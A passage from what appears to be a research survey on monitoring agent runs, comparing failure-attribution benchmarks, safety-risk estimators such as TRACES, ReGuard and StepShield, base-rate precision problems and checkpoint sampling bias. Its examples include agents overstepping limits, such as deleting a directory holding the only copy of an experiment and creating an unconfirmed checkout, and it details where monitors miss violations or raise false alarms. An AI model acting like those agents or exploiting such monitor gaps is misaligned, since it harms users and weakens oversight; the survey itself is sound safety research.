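A reader can also explain what went wrong. The value drop at step 6 of the Matplotlib run shows an engineer where to look, but someone has to read the step to learn that the agent had turned to the wrong class. A reader can also mark a mistake that would hardly lower the value curve because the agent makes it in nearly every attempt.

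The advantage is clearest in runs that succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the task. The outcome label for this run is 1. Restarts from before and after the deletion might even show a rise in value, because the deletion freed the space the build needed.

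### What the annotators marked in Traverse

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 565 on software issues from several versions of SWE-bench, and 102 on bioinformatics analyses from BixBench. They counted a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision instead of merely reading something, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and command-line runs, the researchers checked and standardised step labels from existing datasets. The resulting benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps.

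The annotators agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the annotators would agree independently, because the annotation tool for the science runs displayed a language model's suggestions. The instructions told annotators to check every step themselves, but seeing the same suggestion can still lead two people to choose the same step.

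The first condition limits how closely these labels can match value drops. Most of the decisive steps in Shen and colleagues' coding runs were reads, and under the Traverse rule an annotator cannot mark the read itself. The annotator can mark only a wrong idea that the agent commits to in the accompanying thought.

A marked mistake and a failed run turned out to be quite different things:

| | Software issues | Command-line tasks |
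|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake that still succeeded | 72% | 19% |
| Successful runs that contain a marked mistake | 44% | 23% |
| Failed runs that contain no marked mistake | 50% | 43% |

A model that reproduced these annotations perfectly and raised an alarm at every marked mistake would predict failure on the software issues with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 44%, barely better than chance. On the command-line tasks, the figures would be 57% and 23%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to feedback, since a failing test can reveal an error that a coding agent missed in its own reasoning. They think the failed runs without a marked mistake went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions. This resembles the erosion in most of Shen and colleagues' failed runs. Annotators may also have overlooked some mistakes.

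The step labels also show that errors cluster. On the software issues, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues believe one mistake leads to the next, which may be true, but some clustering would appear anyway because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. In about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step was labelled correct, so an estimator that reads only the latest step would often find no error there.

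### How well language models find the marked step

Rahman and colleagues gave six language models the complete transcripts and asked each for the first mistake, if there was one. No model found the exact step in more than a third of the flawed software or command-line runs. The table shows results for three of the models on software issues. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a marked mistake in which the model reported one, calculated from the published precision and recall.

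| Judge | Exact step | Within three steps | Flawed runs flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

The paper concludes that models can tell that a run contains a mistake much more easily than they can locate it. It bases this on F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which reached 69.9% on software issues and 88.2% on command-line tasks. But most runs in the benchmark contain a mistake, so flagging every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%. The judges did clearly better than that only on the short science runs, where the best F1 was 80.0% and flagging every run would score 54.3%. The best judge also found the exact step in 63.2% of the flawed science runs.

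### How Scout learned to label steps

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to read a complete run, reason about it and label every step. The annotations did not include reasons, so the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it write an explanation for each run. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the annotations at every step and fine-tuned Scout on 1,904 runs from the software and command-line tasks.

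The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which Scout wrote four analyses of each run and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The obvious reward, 1 if all step labels are right and 0 otherwise, gives almost no signal on a long run. If Scout labels each step correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it gets every label right 21% of the time on a 30-step run but only 0.6% of the time on a 100-step run. On the 100-step run, all four analyses will get a reward of 0 in about 98% of cases, and equal rewards don't show which analysis was best.

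Partial credit can create a loophole. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could earn 0.5 by calling every step correct. The researchers therefore multiplied them. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is

r = 0.7 R_c R_i + 0.3 v,

where v is 1 if Scout recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it does not. Calling every step correct now earns 0, and calling every step incorrect earns 0.3. An analysis that catches two out of three wrong steps and wrongly flags 3 out of 27 sound ones earns 0.71. The term with v also gives Scout something to learn from while it still flags the wrong steps. For a run without mistakes, a single false flag forfeits the whole reward.

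This reward does not favour the first mistake over later ones. The flawed command-line runs in the training data contain 7.5 wrong steps on average, and finding the last one raises R_i as much as finding the first. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless state that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, and that this ability carried over to the science runs, which they kept out of training.

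The researchers tested whether Scout makes agents more reliable by using it to pick, from several finished attempts at the same task, the one it rated most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | Success of a single attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
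| BixBench | 50.1% | – | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large but amounts to only seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the single attempts in the table are by Claude Opus 4.6. The best single agent was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8% in one attempt, so Scout's advantage over it was six tasks out of 500. On BixBench, choosing from 16 attempts per task added 3.1 points, a modest benefit in a field outside Scout's training data.

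These gains do not show that locating mistakes helps, because choosing an attempt only requires judging the run as a whole. A model trained on final outcomes can also do this, without annotators, but the comparison did not include such a model.

### An auditor that sees only the prefix

Scout takes finished runs as input, while *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an auditor to monitor a team of agents during a run. After every step, the auditor receives the steps so far and must either let the team continue or raise an alarm that names the decisive error and the agent responsible.

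The AFTraj-2K paper formally defines a decisive error as the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. Taken literally, this would often be the first step, since many failed runs could have gone well from a better start. The paper also describes it as the earliest error from which the agents cannot recover, which is closer to a point of no return. The dataset's labels follow neither description exactly and depend on how the researchers built it.

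AFTraj-2K contains 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs, averaging 11.5 steps. The tasks are short programming exercises, mathematics problems and questions that mostly require research. The researchers kept a successful run only if it had no invalid tool calls and a GPT-5.4 judge found every step consistent with its goal. They made most of the failures by rewriting one step of a successful run to introduce a fault, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In one programming run, for example, the rewritten step claims that code which has just passed its tests has an off-by-one error. The remaining failures occurred naturally. For these, the researchers called GPT-5.4 five times to propose candidate steps and three more times to check each candidate. In at least two of the three checks, the model had to find that the step was a substantive error, that it decided the outcome and that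 no earlier step had already decided it. Because all these judgments came from one model, they may share its errors.

The auditor, AgentForesight-7B, learned from pairs of prefixes that differ by a single step. One stops just before the marked error, where the right answer is to continue, and the other includes the error, where the right answer is an alarm. Reinforcement learning then rewarded alarms more the closer they came to the marked step, and penalised both false alarms and missed errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared it with ten language models, of which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best. Their published scores imply the following counts for the 332 test runs:

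| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, exact step named | 97 | 88 |
| Failed runs, wrong step named | 28 | 54 |
| Failed runs, no alarm | 38 | 21 |
| Successful runs, false alarm | 4 of 169 | 73 of 169 |

The trained auditor detected fewer of the failures than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its main advantage is a lower false-alarm rate, 2.4% compared with 43.2%. The auditor's rate would probably be higher in use, because the filters had removed successful runs with visible errors. Three of its four false alarms came in mathematics runs where an agent briefly reported a wrong result and then corrected itself, which may happen often in ordinary successful runs.

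Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor's F1 score for naming the exact step was 78.9% on programming tasks, where all the failed runs contain an inserted fault, and 77.4% on mathematics tasks, where 84% of them do. It was 48.7% on the remaining tasks, where about two thirds of the failures were natural. The tasks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

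### Longer runs and less agreement

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the earlier benchmark for this kind of work, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with 22 steps on average. Annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper found that language models were unreliable on single runs but more useful in aggregate, since the agent they picked most often was also the one the annotators picked most often. That may be enough to decide which part of a system to improve, but not whether to stop a particular run.

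On Who&When, AgentForesight-7B named the exact step in 57.69% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 38.10%. These percentages cannot be shares of the same number of runs in a set of this size, but they would fit counts such as 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42. The researchers probably scored each model only on the runs where it raised an alarm, in which case AgentForesight-7B may have located no more errors than GPT-4.1.

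*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 much longer failed runs, which average 156 steps, and 60% of them are about travel planning. Annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. In one run, an agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the food budget but left the lodging total wrong.

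Twenty-two computer science students annotated the runs. On runs with more than one annotator, only 40.3% of pairs chose the same step, and 38.1% chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped runs that remained ambiguous. If two annotators agree only when both have found the correct step, and each does so independently, 40% agreement corresponds to an individual accuracy of about 63%. A model that matched a typical annotator might achieve roughly the same accuracy.

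The models score well below it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole log in a single prompt, it found the marked step in 7.6% of runs, and the best existing method raised this to 13.2%. RCTA, the paper's own method, reached 24.1%. It first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks the instructions the agent received, so that it can attribute the failure to a faulty instruction instead of the agent that carried it out. Stronger models helped only a little, with RCTA scoring 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3 on a subset of 200 runs.

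All of these methods were given the complete run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues point out that a decisive step may not be recognisable when it happens, so these scores may understate how hard the task is for an estimator given only the prefix.

### An error in the text or a loss of prospects

Annotators may disagree partly because "decisive error" can mean two things. Under the Traverse rule, it is mainly a decision the agent should not have made on the evidence it had. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines it as an action that makes failure inevitable, so identifying it requires judging whether the agent could still have succeeded afterwards. The LongRCA Bench rule falls between the two, since the error must appear in the transcript and remain unrepaired. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failed run has one correct answer and proposes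 a benchmark that accepts several attributions, each with its reasoning.

A reader who looks for errors in the transcript can judge whether a decision was justified, what the agent misunderstood and which instruction to change. These judgments remain useful when the developer replaces the agent, because deleting the only copy of an experiment is wrong whichever model does it. But the transcript contains only one continuation, so the reader can only guess whether the run would have succeeded without the error. When Shen and colleagues tried other continuations, they found no measurable drop in value at most of the steps that model judges marked.

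Restarting a run from an intermediate step directly measures the agent's chance of success from that point, including whether a new attempt would be better. Restarts cannot show that the agent was at fault, since a drop in that chance may be bad luck, and they do not detect harm that the grader leaves out of its score.

The choice of label also determines what an estimator's output means. After training on first-mistake labels, an output of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that a reader would find an error in the prefix, not a 90% chance that the run will fail. On the Traverse software issues, most runs with such an error went on to succeed. Before using the output to stop runs, a developer would have to measure how often runs with similar scores fail.

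In the Matplotlib run, three of the four judges chose step 17. That step would be useful to an engineer who wants to teach the agent to check its diagnosis, but it comes 11 steps too late for a developer deciding when to restart.

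## Estimating future safety violations instead of task failure

An agent can do lasting damage whether or not it finishes its task, for example by deleting a customer's data or making a payment that nobody approved. A developer who wants to prevent this needs an estimator of harm, which takes the same prefixes as input as an estimator of task success but must be trained on a different outcome label.

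### The safety target

Here the outcome label Y is 1 if the agent follows a given rule throughout the run and 0 otherwise. The risk of a prefix, 1 − V, is therefore the probability that the full run contains a violation.

A coding agent can recover from a bad position, but a safety violation is permanent. Once a prefix contains a violation, the risk is 1 whatever the agent does next. An estimator can therefore score well just by recognising violations that have already happened. To test whether it can forecast them, researchers have to use only prefixes that contain no violation.

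Having fewer steps left makes a task harder to finish but gives the agent fewer chances to do harm. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the safety rule at every step, its chance of breaking it at least once is 9.5% with 100 steps left and 1.0% with ten.

A run can complete its task and still be unsafe. In PrefixGuard's shopping data, 21 of 265 successful runs broke at least one of five rules, yet a good estimator of task success would have rated those runs highly.

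Violations are also rare, which makes continuations a poor source of labels. If each continuation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, all 32 continuations from a prefix would be safe 97% of the time. Researchers mostly use labels for whole runs instead, and collect data in which a large share of the runs are unsafe.

Some methods estimate safety risk instead of task failure. *DreamGuard* (2026) computes one score for harm that the proposed action may cause directly and another for risk that builds up over the prefix. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) labels each prefix by its risk at that point instead of reusing the label for the whole run. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe. Its method, Recast, predicted 88.3% of violations, on average 2.41 turns ahead,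 with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. Recast monitors chats between a user and a model, which are simpler than the runs of an agent that uses tools.

### How TRACES estimates risk

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a risk estimator for tool-using agents on whole-run labels alone. A second language model, the observer, reads the transcript, and TRACES uses the observer's activations at each of the agent's actions, so it needs no access to the agent's own activations. The observer is a frozen Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

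A small network compresses the activations at step t into a list of 256 numbers, z_t. TRACES then compares z_t with eight learned patterns, which the paper calls mechanisms. Each pattern k has a centre c_k and a set of directions U_k in which its examples vary. The match is

s_{t,k} = α sim(z_t, c_k) + β ‖U_kᵀ(z_t − c_k)‖,

where sim is the cosine similarity and α and β are weights. TRACES learns the patterns by trying to reconstruct z_t from them, without using any safety labels. A GRU, the kind of network that PrefixGuard uses, then reads the activations, z_t and the matches, together with how they have changed since the previous step. It returns a risk for every prefix.

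The GRU's training loss has three terms. One is the cross-entropy on the last prefix. Another pushes every prefix of a safe run towards a risk of 0 and the prefixes of an unsafe run towards 1, giving each unsafe prefix a weight proportional to

w_t = max(0, (t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ))^γ.

T is the length of the run, ρ is the share of the run that passes before the weight rises above zero, and γ controls how steeply it rises. The last term penalises the estimator unless later prefixes of an unsafe run score higher than earlier ones by a set margin.

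Li and colleagues chose this schedule because early prefixes contain little evidence, but it also changes what the estimator learns. Suppose that all runs last ten steps, half of them are unsafe, and no prefix gives any clue as to which, so the true risk is 50% throughout. With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1, the weighted term is lowest when the estimator predicts 0% up to step 3, 26% at step 4 and 68% at step 9. The estimate would rise during every run even though the prefixes gave no new evidence. The paper describes the output as the probability that the run will be unsafe, but this loss does not train the estimator to predict that probability.

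### Does the estimate rise before the unsafe act?

The tests used ATBench, with 1,000 runs of which 497 are unsafe, and ASSEBench, with 1,476 safety records and 817 security records. ASSE-Strict applies a stricter standard to ambiguous safety cases. Li and colleagues cut each test run after 20, 40, 60 and 80% of its steps and averaged the four AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Best other method | TRACES with Qwen3-4B | TRACES with Llama-3.1-8B |
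|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ASSE-Safety | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ASSE-Strict | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ASSE-Security | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

TRACES ranks unfinished runs clearly better than the other methods. Part of its lead on ATBench probably comes simply from training on prefixes, because AgentDoG, the next-best method there, was trained only on complete runs. A reduced version of TRACES using only the raw activations still reached 0.72.

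The result on ASSE-Security suggests that much of the evidence is present from the start. An average of 0.97 over four cuts requires an AUROC of at least about 0.87 at the 20% cut. These runs average fewer than six turns, so the estimator's input at that cut is little more than the request and one or two actions. The estimator may be detecting dangerous requests, much as an estimator of task success can detect hard tasks.

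The counts of early alarms (alarms before the last step) below are derived from the published percentages for the Llama version on ATBench. The second row is for the same model trained on copied labels.

| Training | Unsafe runs with an early alarm | Safe runs with an early alarm | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES schedule | 41 of 99 | 13 of 101 | 0.78 |
| Copied labels | 86 of 99 | 66 of 101 | 0.74 |

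By the end of the run, TRACES had flagged 91 of the 99 unsafe runs, so at least 50 of them got their first alarm at the last step. Li and colleagues conclude that copied labels achieve early detection by raising too many alarms. A higher threshold might have fixed that. The difference in AUROC could also be due to chance, since there were only 200 test runs. The schedule had a larger advantage on ASSE-Safety (0.80 compared with 0.67), where the copied labels produced fewer early alarms than TRACES did.

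None of these measures shows whether the estimate rises before the unsafe act. An alarm counts as early if the run continues for at least one more step, even if the agent has already done the harm. The evidence for a rise beforehand comes from single runs. In one, the estimate jumped when the agent copied personal details into a customer database, four steps before the agent ended the run by creating a $129.99 checkout that the user had not confirmed. The jump could be a forecast of the checkout or a response to the copying, which the paper describes as irreversible. The loss also rewards higher scores later in unsafe runs, so a rising curve is weak evidence that TRACES predicts violations in advance.

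The paper also reports cases where TRACES failed. In one run, an agent read an equipment identifier from a video thumbnail and, without checking it, used it to change the configuration of a building's ventilation system. The estimate stayed low until the agent made the change. In another run, the user told the agent to ignore credit limits, and the estimate never rose while the costs accumulated. TRACES also raised a false alarm on an agent that had properly verified a payee before sending a payment reminder.

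The learned patterns give some idea of what TRACES reacts to. The pattern most closely associated with unsafe runs describes an agent that gets irrelevant web pages from its tools and carries on regardless, and 96.7% of its strongest examples came from unsafe runs. The pattern may be a real warning sign or a quirk of how the benchmark simulates tools.

Other work also finds that early prefixes are the hardest to judge. *JANUS* (2026) varied how much of each run a guard could read. The average attack success rate over three benchmarks was 28.0% when the guard saw the first quarter of the run, 17.5% when it saw the first half and 7.2% when it saw all of it.

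### A monitor with a fallback

An alarm doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. A coding agent can usually stop, but a car that stops steering near an obstacle may hit it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a monitor together with a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. They call the combination ReGuard.

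ReGuard uses a different kind of value, borrowed from control theory. A margin ℓ measures how far the current state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and turns negative when failure occurs. The safety value is

M = max over policies of (min over all later times of ℓ),

which is the smallest margin that the best possible policy would leave. If M is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The prefix value V is the current agent's own chance of staying safe, so a reckless driver can have a V near 0 while M is still positive. Because M doesn't depend on the agent, one guardrail can protect several agents. The monitor estimates M for each proposed action and substitutes the fallback's action if the estimate is zero or less.

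ReGuard learns these values in a simulator. Leaving aside discounting and chance, the value of an action is the smaller of the margin right after it and the value of the best next action. Repeated training carries information about distant failures back to the actions that made them unavoidable.

In one simulation, set in an online shop, an agent has to remove five of the seven items in a $469.89 cart to bring it under a $50 budget. An unguarded Llama-3.1-8B agent first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have finished with a total of $31.46. Then it removed the $14.47 item, which raised the lowest total it could reach to $50.99, so its two remaining removals could no longer meet the budget. This agent checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard brought the same cart down to $40.94.

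Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, in three simulated settings:

- When it steered a car using text descriptions of the road, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of attempts. GPT-5, prompted to use minimal reasoning, managed 39.5%. A version of ReGuard that knew the exact positions reached 85.2%.
- In the shop, it met the budget for seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also met it for seven, and the Llama-3.1-8B agent for five.
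- As an adviser to a simulated driver, it raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers gave it the correct steering action in the prompt, so this tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

The driving monitor rarely raised false alarms, but it approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Even with a good recovery policy, this monitor hardly improved the success rate, because its warnings came too late for recovery. Predicting further ahead, as ReGuard does, requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many tool-using agents do not have. Each guardrail also learns only one fixed rule.

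Agents without such a simulator can ask a language model to predict the consequences of an action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In office-style workflows, letting the predictions block actions raised all four agents' rule-compliance scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one of the four. With predictions, the workflow tasks used 6.3 times as many tokens.

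The gains in safety scores are not good evidence that the predictions were right. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions for one agent, its safety score rose further, from 85.1 to 90.1, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by doing very little. In a separate test on recorded runs, several of seven prediction models detected far fewer risky actions when predicting more than one action ahead. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions were safe. Some of the drop in detection is unavoidable, since each recording shows only one way the run could have continued.

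### What StepShield measures

To judge the timing of an alarm, researchers need to know when the violation began. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent runs for this purpose. Language models generated the runs from 127 incident patterns, and reviewers checked the step at which each violation starts. The main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected violating runs in which the monitor's first alarm comes when the violation starts or up to three steps later.

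On 108 violating runs and 108 clean runs, three of the monitors did as follows:

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns, then the model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

Alarms at random steps would have an early intervention rate of 24%, so the text patterns detected many violating runs without indicating when the violation began. GPT-4.1-mini usually raised its alarm at the exact step where the violation began. It reads each action before the computer executes it, so an alarm at that step can still prevent the harm.

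StepShield gives no credit for an alarm before the violation starts, whereas the early-detection rate for TRACES counts any alarm before the last step. An estimator that correctly predicted a violation five steps ahead would therefore fail on StepShield. The benchmark is also poorly suited to testing such predictions, because the generated agents behave plausibly until the violation, and the steps before it may contain no warning.

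### When violations are rare

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a million runs, the monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 runs with violations, but also 99,900 of the 999,000 safe runs. Only 900 of its 100,800 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.9%.

The published monitors would have the same problem. The table shows the precision their reported rates imply when violations are common and when they are rare. The middle column uses the 8.1% share of violating runs in StepShield's largest test set.

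| Monitor | Half of runs violate | 8.1% violate | 1 in 1,000 violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 44% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini on StepShield | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Recast | 88% | 39% | 0.7% |
| TRACES on ATBench, early alarms | 76% | 22% | 0.3% |

If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, a monitor with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is this low would take over 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm. A monitor with no false alarms in 108 safe runs could still have a false-alarm rate close to 3%.

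A low precision is tolerable if responding to an alarm takes little effort. The developer could pass each flagged run to a second monitor before interrupting anyone. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the precision would rise from 0.9% to 7.5%. In practice, the two monitors are likely to mistake some of the same harmless behaviour for violations.

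### Evidence from real use

Snowflake, a data-storage and analytics company, reviewed 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 detections, listed two more as candidates, left 26 unresolved and found that the other 561 were authorised work. The detector's precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the 28 open cases are confirmed. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks.

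Snowflake warns that these results do not represent accuracy in production. The reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so they couldn't tell how many violations the detector missed. The company also cites an accuracy of 98.2% for fast decision models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy means little for rare events. If one session in 1,000 contained a violation, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

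Olickel (2026), in *Models watching models*, tested one such fast model, Jev, on 220,297 recorded tool calls from the software company Southbridge AI. Jev flagged 3,814 of them (1.7%) and caught 10 of 18 hazards that the company had reviewed. About 1% of its decisions changed on a second try. These figures are per call, so if flags were independent, a session of 100 calls would have an 83% chance of at least one flag.

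OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It restored limited access after building new evaluations, improving the model's alignment, adding a monitor for whole sequences of actions, and giving users more control.

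Neither Snowflake's review nor Olickel's test gives the recall and false-alarm rate of an estimator that scores unfinished runs in deployment. No company seems to have published both figures for such an estimator, although some may have measured them internally.

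## How the choice of checkpoints biases labels, training and tests

When researchers cut a finished run into prefixes, they already know how long it lasted, how it ended and sometimes where an annotator found an error. None of this information is available to a monitor following a live run. If it influences which prefixes enter the training data, the estimator learns a different risk from the one present in live runs, and a test built the same way can fail to reveal the difference.

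A made-up example shows how large these effects can be. An agent makes 100 attempts at similar tasks. Sixty succeed after 10 steps and 40 fail after 30 steps, so the failure rate is 40%. During the first 10 steps, successful and failed runs look alike. The figures below for this example are calculated from these assumptions.

### Long runs count too much or too little

With a checkpoint at every step, the 60 successful runs of 10 steps supply 600 prefixes and the 40 failed runs of 30 steps supply 1,200, so 67% of the prefixes come from failed runs. An estimator with no information about how far the run has gone, perhaps because its input is only the latest few steps, will predict a 67% risk of failure at every step. That is correct for a step picked at random from all the logs, but it is too high at step 5, when 40 of the 100 active runs will fail, and too low at step 15, when all the remaining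 runs will fail.

The simplest remedy is to include the step number in the input, as Liang and colleagues do. The estimator can then learn a risk of 40% up to step 10 and 100% after it. Researchers who predict the outcomes of business processes, such as orders or hospital treatments, met this problem earlier. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) notes that training on all prefixes favours longer cases, and describes two remedies. The first is to cap the prefix length. A cap of ten steps would leave 600 prefixes from successes and 400 from failures, which gives the correct 40% but leaves no training data for later steps. The second is to leave gaps between checkpoints, which saves computation but does not remove the bias here. Taking every fifth step from step 1 leaves 120 prefixes from successes and 240 from failures, which is still 67% failures.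 *Measuring the Stability of Process Outcome Predictions in Online Settings* (2023) uses a separate model for each prefix length, which also works, but in the example the model for step 15 would have only 40 runs to learn from.

Another common approach, used in PrefixGuard's loss, is to give every run the same total weight by weighting each prefix by 1/T, where T is the run's final length. This weighting brings the overall share of failures back to 40% but creates a new error at each step. At step 5, the 60 successes have a combined weight of 60 × 1/10 = 6 and the 40 failures have 40 × 1/30 = 1.33. The predicted risk is 1.33/7.33, or 18%, less than half the true risk.

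| Training data | Predicted risk at step 5 | Predicted risk at step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 40% | 100% |
| Every step, step number unknown | 67% | 67% |
| Every step, step number known | 40% | 100% |
| Weight 1/T, step number unknown | 40% | 40% |
| Weight 1/T, step number known | 18% | 100% |

A general rule explains the 18%. Take all prefixes that look the same to the estimator, and let the weight of a prefix be its chance of selection times its weight in the loss. Then

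learned odds of failure = true odds × (average weight of failures / average weight of successes).

The true odds at step 5 are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The weights are 1/30 and 1/10, so the learned odds are a third of that, 0.22, which is a risk of 18% instead of 40%. If the weight depends only on what the estimator reads, the two average weights are equal and the odds stay correct. A weight based on the final length T breaks this condition because T is known only after the run ends. The error is smaller when T can be predicted from the prefix, but early prefixes seldom contain enough information. In *Predicting Process-Level Behavior* (2026), a benchmark study of business processes, models given a single event could hardly distinguish long cases from short ones.

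Random sampling can have the same effect as explicit weights. For the version of Precog-RM that reads unfinished runs, Gill and colleagues cut each training run at a step chosen uniformly at random, so each step of a 30-step run is a third as likely to be chosen as each step of a 10-step run. When they stopped runs at a confidence of 80%, only 74 to 77% of the stopped runs ended as predicted, so the model may be overconfident. The sampling might contribute to this, but so might the tasks being new to the model.

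Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the patients of one hospital or, here, the prefixes of one run, and its size is informative if it is related to the outcome. According to *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus statement on trials that randomise whole clusters, weighting people equally and weighting clusters equally answer different questions, and both can be legitimate. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* adds that when observations are weighted by 1/N, where N is the cluster size, the size can confound the association between a predictor and the outcome. A run-time monitor needs the risk among the runs that have reached the current step, rather than either of these averages.

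Developers who want to stop long runs from dominating can weight by step instead. Each prefix at step t gets a weight of one divided by the number of runs that reach step t, which is 1/100 up to step 10 and 1/40 after it. All steps then count equally, and an estimator that takes the step number as input still learns the correct 40%. This weighting adds noise, because the few runs that reach late steps have a large influence.

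The weighting matters for locating failures even if the estimator still ranks runs well. With 1/T weights, the estimated value in a failed run falls from 0.82 to 0 at step 11, instead of from 0.60 to 0. Both drops occur because the run continues past the step at which successful runs end, even if nothing went wrong at step 11. If the agent made an invisible but fatal mistake at step 2, the true value dropped there, and the estimator places the drop nine steps late.

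### Checkpoints placed by how the run ends

Some studies place checkpoints at fixed fractions of the final length. Halfway through, a successful run in the example is at step 5 and a failed one is at step 15. An estimator trained on these prefixes can reach an AUROC of 1 using only the step number. In use, it would assign no risk to any run at step 5, although 40% of them will fail. The halfway point of a live run also can't be identified, because the final length isn't known yet. The TRACES tests cut runs at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of their steps, so their scores may partly reflect run length if safe and unsafe runs differ in it. Checkpoints at fixed steps avoid this problem, but the test loses runs as they end, and at step 15 of the example there are no successful runs left to compare.

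An estimator trained on checkpoints just before the end also learns the signs of an ending, which early prefixes do not contain. Agents that are about to succeed often run a final test and tidy up, whereas agents that are about to fail may be repeating themselves near the step limit. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes a similar problem in medicine. Studies that compare patients with and without a disease often use data from a period that does not represent what a doctor has at the time of diagnosis. These studies overstate the importance of signs that appear close to the outcome, which the paper links to exaggerated effects and failed replications.

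Using the future to choose or weight the prefixes given to the estimator is harmful, but using it for labels is not a mistake in itself, since every copied label does so. StopLoss even uses a run's final length in its labels: it labels all excerpts from failed runs "abort", and labels those from successful runs "deliver" at the last two steps and "continue" before that. This does not bias the probability of "abort", because both other labels mean success.

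### Comparing runs at the same step

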